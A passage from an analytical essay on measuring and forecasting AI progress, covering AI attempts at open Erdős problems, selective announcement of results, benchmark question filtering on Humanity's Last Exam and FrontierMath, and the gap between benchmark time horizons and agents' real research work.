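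Two months later, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of those and found that 137 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them solved a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 solved the intended problem, but nine of those problems already had solutions in the literature. Only four solutions seemed to be new, and the team's experts thought none of them would make a research paper by itself.

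There were at one point nine apparently new solutions. The number fell as the team and outside experts searched the literature, and none of the reductions came from mathematical errors. If DeepMind had announced each solution as soon as someone had checked the mathematics, it could have reported more than twice as many new results as remained after the literature search.

Other announcements did go out too soon. People on social media briefly credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333, which already had a published solution. The model also helped solve problem 397, which turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao as calling the model's proof for problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Feng and colleagues note that an earlier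 solution then turned up, although the model had used a different argument.

Tao's January post recommended a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that tries to record attempts whatever their outcome. Its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, gives answers labels such as incorrect, trivial, known or accepted. Tao put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that rate would produce roughly six to twelve solutions. If each of 600 independent attempts, one per problem, had a 1% chance of success, the chance of solving at least one problem would be 99.8%. A report that AI had solved an open Erdős problem was therefore almost inevitable, and it was little evidence of how AI would do on the typical problem, which Tao thought was still out of reach.

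That was true of the models available in January. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested newer models on much harder problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Two other OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money.

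| Test | Tried | Solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aletheia (Feng and colleagues) | 700 problems | 4 apparently new solutions | 0.6% |
| An earlier agent that wrote formal proofs | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 conjectures | 5 | 7.4% |

These shares don't show a trend, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. The counts are also flawed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating Aletheia's 13 correct answers out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since some of the answers came from the literature and some of the 700 problems were not really open. Counting only the four new solutions excludes the answers from the literature, but the 700 still include problems that were not really open. In the test of 353 statements,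 the nine successes covered only seven problems, and the agent unambiguously settled four of those. Astra's scores may be too low, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean.

Still, the Astra runs show how different the same work would look without the failures. OpenAI could truthfully have announced that its model had settled five important Erdős problems, including one from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", and that the cheapest successful attempts at the five cost less than $1,600 in total. But the full set of attempts cost more than $220,000. Astra also made 172 further attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures and solved none of them.

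The full counts also contain evidence of real progress. Bloom estimates on Epoch AI's page for the benchmark that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before this test. A single model then solved five more, including two that it solved in every completed attempt (six out of six and four out of four). Selective announcement did not produce these results, because Bloom had fixed the list of problems beforehand.

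Published papers make AI look much more successful than these tests do. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers that made substantial use of AI and found 717 mentions of named open problems. Only 103 of those mentions, about one in seven, were of problems that remained open. In the single-attempt test of GPT-6 Astra, 66 of the 68 conjectures remained open. Much of the difference must come from the papers' easier problems and the human help involved, and mathematicians seldom publish their own failures either. But someone who read only the papers would greatly overestimate how often AI solves the open problems it is given. In April, Tao described the situation as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

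Unreported failures matter less for some milestones than for others. One correct proof is enough to settle whether any AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, however many attempts failed, so this objection doesn't apply to the proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. But judging whether AI can reliably do some kind of research requires counting the failures as well as the successes. Unreported failures can also mislead people who take a single success as a sign that AI has become good at a whole field and then expect the field's other milestones to come early.

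### What a laboratory can leave out

Tao points out in the August essay that announcements often omit how many attempts were made, how much humans helped, how much computing power was used and how much of the solution was already in the literature. A company can also decide which tests to enter, which model to use and when to publish.

First Proof, a series of tests that mathematicians set up in 2026, gives some idea of how much these choices matter. Each round has ten research-level problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never put online. In the first round, in February, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and published every answer, which is unusually open. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six answers had "a high chance of being correct". Within days the company withdrew one of the six, for problem 2, and lowered its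 claim to at least five.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also describes how staff obtained the answers. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems they picked the best of a few attempts, which can raise a score a good deal by itself. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three independent tries, although someone still has to recognise the correct answer. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. Without this account, nobody outside the company could have distinguished these results from those of ten single, unaided attempts.

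For the second round, the organisers required public models and set stricter rules. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Anthropic helped to fund the round but did not enter a model. A company might stay out because it expects a poor result or because it lacks staff time, and the public record looks the same in both cases. The best academic system, which could consult several companies' models, answered six or seven of the ten problems essentially correctly, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro answered four or five. AI did well here even though the organisers counted every failure, so low success rates on the Erdős problems reflect the difficulty of those problems as well as the inclusion of failures.

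On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Astra produced them before its release and that all ten had proofs in Lean, so the proofs are not in doubt. But Adamczewski and Bloom include this announcement among those that are hard to interpret as evidence of general ability, because announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". Ten successes in 12 attempts would be much stronger evidence than ten in 1,000.

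### Filters that make AI look slow

Failed predictions can also attract publicity, especially when famous people make them. Widely publicized predictions tend to be bold, so a collection of them, such as the AI Forecast Ledger, where one in five succeeded, will have a higher failure rate than predictions in general. The ledger's predictions also have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate how many successes to expect.

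The ledger's grading has further problems. One of its four failures is a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger judged this by whether AI had displaced radiologists, and cites a 17.3% rise in their number. The rise shows that the advice was bad, but it doesn't show how well AI could read scans in 2021. The ledger also credits its one success, the olympiad gold medal, to Yudkowsky, although he gave a similar feat only a 16% chance.

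Predictions of fast progress also come due first. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed when 2026 began. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away can't be judged for years unless such a system appears sooner. A collection of public predictions can therefore fill up with optimists' failures before most of the cautious predictions are due, so truncation can also make AI progress look slow.

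When companies hold back their strongest models, the public sees milestones later than they happen. In the first round of First Proof, companies' internal systems did far better than their public ones. A forecast about public models might be marked right, or even too fast, even though a private model had passed the milestone months earlier. A delay of a few months can change whether a forecast with a one-year deadline is judged right, though it hardly matters to a forecast for 2050.

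Lists of open problems hide progress too, because a problem leaves the list once someone solves it. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so Bloom could not include it among the 68 he chose in August. The share of problems in the Erdős database with solutions rose from 35.5% in September 2025 to 47.2% in October 2026, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*. The number of unsolved problems hardly changed, going from 640 to 645, because the database also grew by 229 problems in that time. The status of 177 problems changed to resolved, but the dates in the database don't show how many were solved by AI, how many by people, and how many already had overlooked solutions.

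## The view that AI is ahead mainly on tasks that are easy to check

People can skew the record of AI forecasts by choosing questions mostly about abilities that are easy to measure. On this view, AI has beaten many forecasts of test scores, but its practical usefulness has grown no faster than forecasters expected.

Epoch AI quotes Patel as saying that models get "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict", while their usefulness grows only as fast as people with long timelines expect. People with short timelines expect AI to match human workers within a few years. Read literally, this means impressive results arrived when people with short timelines predicted, not earlier. A forecaster between the two camps would have seen high test scores arrive sooner than expected and useful work arrive later.

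Patel drew partly on his own experience. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he said he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools to tidy up the show's transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, self-contained language tasks. That December, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the many companies that build practice environments for models, for example to teach them to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to start learning on the job as people do.

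Patel has since moved towards the optimists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2030.

### The double filter

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model tries to fix the same bug 100 times and succeeds four times. A program can find the four good attempts in minutes by running tests. A person who needed an hour to judge each attempt would take 100 hours, and a company may want to train on thousands of bugs.

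Forecast questions also need a clear way to score the result. "Will a model score 80% on this benchmark by December?" is easy to resolve, but people would disagree about the answer to "Will AI be good at running a research project?" Easy scoring therefore speeds up progress on a task and makes it more likely that someone will ask for a forecast about it.

Suppose AI might gain 1,000 abilities, of which 200 are easy to check. Forecasting questions cover 100 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800. AI gains 70% of the easy-to-check abilities before their median forecast dates, but only 40% of the others. It would then beat the forecast on 86 of the 140 questions, or 61%, compared with 46% of all 1,000 abilities. Forecasters would seem to have underestimated AI progress, even though they had slightly overestimated it overall.

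This example assumes that forecasters didn't allow for faster progress on tasks that are easy to check. If they had, their median dates for those tasks would have been earlier, and AI would have done only about half of the tasks before those dates. The double filter explains why AI does well on the questions people ask, but it explains why AI beat forecasts only if forecasters overlooked the filter.

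Some forecasters did allow for AI's advantage on tasks that are easy to check. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents expected high scores on SWE-Bench Verified because coding suits models trained to reason and because companies tune their models for that benchmark. The survey's median forecast turned out too high. On RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning problems, respondents with high forecasts mentioned the fast feedback. The median forecast was 1.1, where 1 is a human expert's level, and the result was 1.13. By contrast, the LEAP experts predicted progress on FrontierMath about four years too late, even though a program can check its answers.

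### From a bug to a research project

A problem in SWE-Bench Verified begins with a fault that someone reported in a real Python project. The model reads the report, searches the code for the cause and edits the code to fix it. A program then runs tests that the faulty code failed, along with others that it passed, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. If every test passes, the model has solved the problem. This makes grading easy and leaves no need for argument, but it checks only what the tests cover. A fix can pass them all and still be so hard to read that the project's maintainers would reject it.

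A research project takes far longer to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers use AI, describes the steps in improving a model. Researchers have to design the improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that worked to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. If the final model is no better, it may be hard to tell which of many decisions was to blame. Even if it is better, it may be unclear whether another project would have been worth more.

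Some parts of research are much easier to check than others. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, distinguishes two kinds of judgement that researchers need. They have to guess whether a gain in a small experiment will hold in a large one, which they can check by running the large one. They also have to judge whether what they measured matters, which no quick experiment can show.

ronbodkin put this distinction into a model of AI progress. If AI improves equally fast at both kinds of judgement, the model predicts that AI will match or beat top experts at nearly all mental work in June 2027. If it improves at judging what matters only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The "sixth" is an assumption, so the calculation shows how much could depend on hard-to-check skills but not how far AI lags on them.

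The tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to AI agents between January and August 2026 show a similar division. Use of agents grew for every kind of research activity, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. This could mean that agents plan badly or that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

### Naam's comparison

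The writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He compared the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the time horizons implied by benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

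To estimate the benchmark horizons, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR time horizons. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare the companies' data with estimates for the same models. When Naam instead used an estimate of 26.7 hours for the strongest AI on 1 September, the ratios rose to 133 and 177. These ratios imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

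Naam's explanation is similar to the double filter. Benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark as a success or failure, so they favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

However, METR and OpenAI measure different things. METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for which they timed people with relevant expertise on a fixed set of tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80%.

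OpenAI studied tasks that its researchers had chosen to give to agents. It used estimates of how long each task would take a person, without timing anyone, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. The September analysis left out cases whose outcome was uncertain, so it probably excluded many of the tasks that are hardest to check. If agents fail more often at those tasks, even OpenAI's figures overstate how well AI does real work.

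Other differences make the agents look worse. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's November report, which cover tasks completed without human intervention, so an agent that finishes a job after one helpful remark doesn't count as successful. Interventions were common in the six months before the September report, when over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one. Researchers also sometimes ask for things that can't be done, an objection Naam responds to. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall.

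Task lengths may not be comparable either. A researcher who knows a company's code might need an hour for a job that would take an equally skilled outsider most of a day. The same job would then count as short in one dataset and long in the other.

OpenAI's success rates show how much the choice of 80% matters. The lower half of this table shows the results of fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as three and six hours long. These results are rough because each curve has only two points.

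| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 80% figure for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. It is only about an eighth of the 50% figure because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so agents often fail at short tasks and succeed at long ones. Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening, and the implied horizon at 80% success barely grew. But at 50% success it grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, faster than METR's historical trend of a little under two doublings a year. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better choices of task could account for part of that growth.

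The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain too. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and 26.7 hours is an extrapolation well beyond that. It is more than eight times the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published in May for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Even that measured figure is about 15 times the 12 minutes at OpenAI. Some of the remaining difference could come from Anthropic being ahead of OpenAI, another objection Naam replies to.

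Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how reliably agents do ordinary research work, but the ratios of 33 and 41 are too fragile to measure the gap. Google's own conclusions are consistent with Naam's. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

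The comparison is weaker evidence about forecasts. Naam also compared the companies' data with *AI 2027*, whose horizons were 111 and 114 times too long, but that scenario had much faster progress than most forecasts. The LEAP panel forecast METR's horizon on METR's tasks, not success on whatever work researchers choose to delegate. People who treated a benchmark forecast as a forecast of practical work would have been wrong, but that doesn't show that forecasts of practical work were too fast.

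In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the practical target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. This would be a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal. A practical milestone arriving on time is what the view would predict, although OpenAI relied on its own measurements and its definition covers only well-defined tasks.

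### Tests of usable work

In September 2025 OpenAI tried to measure usefulness more directly with GDPval, a test based on the work of human professionals. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that the best model's work, from Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat experts' work in 47.6% of blind comparisons on 220 tasks. Leading models also completed the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people.

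GDPval is evidence against a strict form of the view, because models came close to matching experts on office work, whose quality is often a matter of judgement. But matching an expert about half the time doesn't make a worker twice as productive, because someone has to check which attempts are good. Suppose a task takes an expert five hours, and an AI almost instantly produces an attempt that is usable half the time. If checking the attempt takes six minutes, the expert needs 2.6 hours on average, including redoing the failures, and works almost twice as fast. If checking takes two and a half hours, the average is five hours and the AI saves no time. Ease of checking therefore affects how useful a model is at work, as well as how quickly it learns.

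METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot from November 2026 that randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The improvement in the models carried over to people's work in this case, but METR had chosen a task that can be scored by timing the script. The pilot therefore doesn't show how much a better model helps with work in which the goal is unclear.

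The same limit applies to METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has sped up to 1.9 times its historical rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this estimate came from benchmark improvement on clearly defined tasks, and that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also includes other evidence from inside the company, but outsiders can't weigh most of it because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative.

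In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers gave a mixed account of the agents they use. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, they credited people. But they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important training ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

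In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would nevertheless have given up 40% of their team's staff to have frontier agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is good only at tests. It fits better with the narrower claim that AI is most useful for work that people can check, since researchers can run the code an agent writes and ignore its weaker ideas about what to study.

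### Revenue and famous proofs

Revenue counts against Patel's version of the view. Customers have no reason to care about a benchmark unless it helps them, and AI companies' revenue beat both the AI Digest survey's forecast for 2025 and the LEAP superforecasters' forecast for 2026. Epoch AI thought the AI Digest survey results largely supported Patel but called revenue a possible counterpoint, since it suggested that AI was becoming useful faster than either camp had predicted. Results on most of the survey's benchmarks were close to the median forecasts while revenue was almost double its forecast, which is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from Patel's version.

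Revenue does less damage to the double filter. If customers pay mainly for help with programming, fast revenue growth would show that checkable work is valuable, not that AI has become good at other kinds. Spending can also grow faster than results. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. OpenAI says that rises like this can reflect more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave, as well as more work. (These are valuations of internal use, not sales.)

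The proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis show that checkable tasks need not be narrow exercises. Lean can check a proof, but mathematicians can't use that check to work out which ideas to try, and people had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. AI got far enough ahead to solve problems that no one had solved before. These results still fit the double filter, because a computer can check even the most original work in mathematics.

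Mathematics is this easy to check only when the proof is written in a formal language. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Someone had to find that error after publication, which is closer to how people check most other research.

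Ease of checking also fails to predict some of the differences in agents' success rates inside OpenAI. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Programmers can test such code, so given the double filter we would expect agents to succeed at it more often than at monitoring, which seems to call for more judgement. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder, in which case length and difficulty matter more here than ease of checking.

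On this view, AI will also keep lagging on hard-to-check work even if AI research itself speeds up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds this "fuzzy-task bottleneck" plausible but takes no firm position on it. He points out that METR's report on Anthropic covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives people who expect a lack of data to stall progress in other fields no reason to change their minds. ronbodkin quotes a related argument from the writer Tom Reed that in most fields outside coding, the necessary data will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, progress in those fields will depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI, and forecasters who extrapolate from benchmark scores will expect it too soon.

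## Whether tests built around model failures exaggerate the surprise

Some of the steepest rises in AI scores have come on benchmarks whose designers sought questions that AI could not answer. Scores on such a test start near zero, so progress can look more sudden than it was. Beating forecasts on these tests is a separate matter, since forecasters can see the low starting score too.

### How the designers chose their questions

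Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised it, and nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. Writers had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that about 13,000 questions passed this check, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Human reviewers then cut these to about 6,000, from which the organisers took 2,500 public questions and a private set.

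To create FrontierMath, by contrast, Epoch AI had more than 60 mathematicians write new, unpublished problems with answers that a program could check and that nobody had more than a 1% chance of guessing. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes reviews for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, but no step for dropping problems because a model had solved them. The problems were very hard, and in November 2024 none of six leading models solved more than 2% of them.

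Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of 50 even harder problems, and this time it did choose them with a model in mind. By April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the earlier problems. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, mathematicians earned $7,500 for each new problem that o4-mini could not solve. Thirty of them met in Berkeley for a weekend in May to finish the set, and found ten problems it could not solve. Epoch AI asked them to make their problems harder to solve with the strategies AI was then using, and the judges chose the best problem based partly on how long they expected AI to be unable to solve it.

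### The scores since then

| Test | Top score at launch | In between | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (o1, early 2025) | 25.3% (GPT-5) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Under 2% (November 2024) | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro), 87% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 94% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 6.3% (o4-mini, July 2025) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro), 88% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

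The first and last figures in each row come from somewhat different tests. Anthropic reported the 74.2% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) for a model that had tools, whereas models in the launch evaluation only had to give their reasoning and an answer. Companies have also been able to see the public questions since early 2025, so *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Nature version of the exam's paper, lists later models separately.

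*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports a starting score of 6.3% on Tier 4, or three of the 48 private problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, puts it at about 5%. The latest score is 40 of 41 private problems. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem in the set that no earlier model had solved.

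The test has fewer problems now because many of the originals were faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 42% of all FrontierMath problems were corrected or removed in June 2026, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. If no model could earn a mark on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was about three-fifths of that maximum. On that assumption, the repairs account for nearly half of the rise from 38% to 88%. They make little difference to the overall rise from o4-mini's score, because its three successes would still be only about 10% of the sound problems.

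OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems, but this access doesn't seem to explain the high scores. The 88% score came from an Anthropic model, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

### What filtering does to a score

Filtering can produce a small rise in scores even if AI doesn't improve. Suppose a model tries 10,000 candidate questions. On half of them it has a 20% chance of being right each time, and on the other half it is never right. It answers about 1,000 correctly, and the designers drop those, leaving 9,000. The model can sometimes answer 4,000 of these. On a second try it gets about 20% of those 4,000 right, or 800, so the same model's score on the remaining questions rises from zero to about 8.9%.

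In general, if p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly:

expected score after filtering = average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of (1 − p)

A perfectly consistent model, for which every p is either 0 or 1, would score zero on the second try. A more erratic model seems to gain more. Repeated filtering shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. If the designers in the example kept only questions the model had failed four times, the model would still score 5.8% on the fifth try.

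Real models are erratic enough for this to matter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems each time, but only eight different problems in all. It must therefore have solved four problems in both runs and two only in the second. If Epoch AI had removed the six problems solved in the first run, GPT-5 Pro would have scored two out of 42, or about 5%, on the second.

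The launch scores on both tests largely fit this pattern. The models that Phan and colleagues used to filter questions later scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. The Nature version attributes their above-zero scores to chance in how models answer, and warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. On Tier 4, the highest score in July 2025 belonged to o4-mini, the model that the mathematicians had earned money for stumping.

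This kind of luck explains almost none of the later gains. The starting scores of 8% and 6.3% come from a fresh attempt after filtering, so they already include the rebound. The rebound could account for the first eight of the 74 points on Humanity's Last Exam and the first six of the 98 on Tier 4. The rest must come from better models, tools, corrected problems and perhaps some leaked questions.

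Removing the questions that some models answer correctly can also make models not used in the filter look better by comparison. Suppose two equally good models each reliably know a different tenth of the questions, and the designers filter with one of them. That model scores zero on the remaining questions and the other scores 11%, which would look like progress if the second model came out later. Humanity's Last Exam shows little sign of this effect. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, scored 7.8%. Both scores are close to that of o1, which was used in the filter.

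Filtering inflates apparent progress far more by removing the questions that models could already answer. If an exam had included all 70,000 attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam, and the 57,000 that failed the check were separate questions that models kept answering correctly, the top score would have started at about 83%. The improvement from 8% to 74.2% on the hard questions would then have raised the score on this larger exam to about 95%, a gain of 12 points instead of 66. This example overstates the contrast, since many attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, but it shows that the gain in points depends heavily on which questions the designers kept.

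### Low scores and slow forecasts

So a hard test makes progress look fast, but that doesn't mean forecasters will underestimate that progress. Someone who knows that the top score is 8% will forecast a lower score for next year than someone who thinks it is 83%, and the forecast error is the gap between the forecast and the result, wherever the score began. The test's design leads to forecasts that are too slow only if forecasters misread the low starting score.

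People do sometimes misread low scores on such tests. Scientific American took the scores of under 2% on FrontierMath as "showing these LLMs lacked the ability to reason", although leading models were by then scoring over 90% on two older mathematics tests, GSM-8K and MATH. Anyone who believed that the models couldn't reason would have expected FrontierMath to stay hard for a long time. By contrast, when the best score on their own test was 8%, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

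Adding percentage points, as Todd did, is another way to go wrong. When o3 took the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, a forecaster might have expected the next advance of the same size to add another 22 points, making 46%. But an extra point is harder to win when a score is close to 0% or 100% than when it is in the middle. Log-odds allow for this. For a score p, they are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

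log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.89 and a score of 24% has log-odds of −1.15, so o3's step was 2.74. Another step of 2.74 leads to 1.59, a score of about 83%. The two forecasters' predictions differ by 37 points even though they agree about the size of the next advance.

Neither method predicts how long the next step will take, and forecasters did better on this than the arithmetic suggests. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, made around the time of o3's jump, was almost exactly right. A forecast of a second step of 2.74 in log-odds within the year would have been more than 40 points too high, because the gain in 2025 was about 0.8. Scores on a test can therefore start near zero and rise sharply without leading forecasters to expect too little progress.

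However, that forecast may have been right partly by luck. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If models could not score on those, the highest possible score in 2025 was about 57%, and the actual top score of 40.7% meant solving about 71% of the sound problems. Forecasters could not have known this, and on a corrected version of the test, the same median might have been well below the result. The LEAP experts' forecast of 75% for 2030 would also have been impossible to reach on the original problems, but it turned out to be far too low on the corrected ones.

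Readers can also make too much of a high score on a hard test. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath with tools but was worse at proof-based competition problems than the post's writer had been in ninth grade. The model also solved 28% of the problems in what was then the hardest tier, barely below its average, which is odd if the tiers measure difficulty for AI as they do for people. Someone who took the 32% to mean that the model was a third of the way to being a research mathematician would have expected too much of it, at least in the short run.

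How quickly a score climbs also depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty, which nobody can tell while every model is failing nearly all of them. A modest improvement in models can raise the score from near zero to near perfect if the questions are about equally hard, but the same improvement raises it much less if they range from fairly easy to nearly impossible. Not knowing the range makes forecasts for new tests more uncertain, but it doesn't by itself make them too low.

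### When tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. Designers then build a harder one. Humanity's Last Exam was created because models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, and Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath when models had done the same on MATH. Now that FrontierMath's Tier 4 is saturated too, attention can move to the 68 unsolved Erdős conjectures that Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presented as a benchmark. A pre-release version of Astra solved only two of them when given one attempt at each.

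It isn't always clear when a test has become too easy to measure further progress. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third and latest version of a series of reasoning tests. ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using its standard harness (the software through which a model takes the test).

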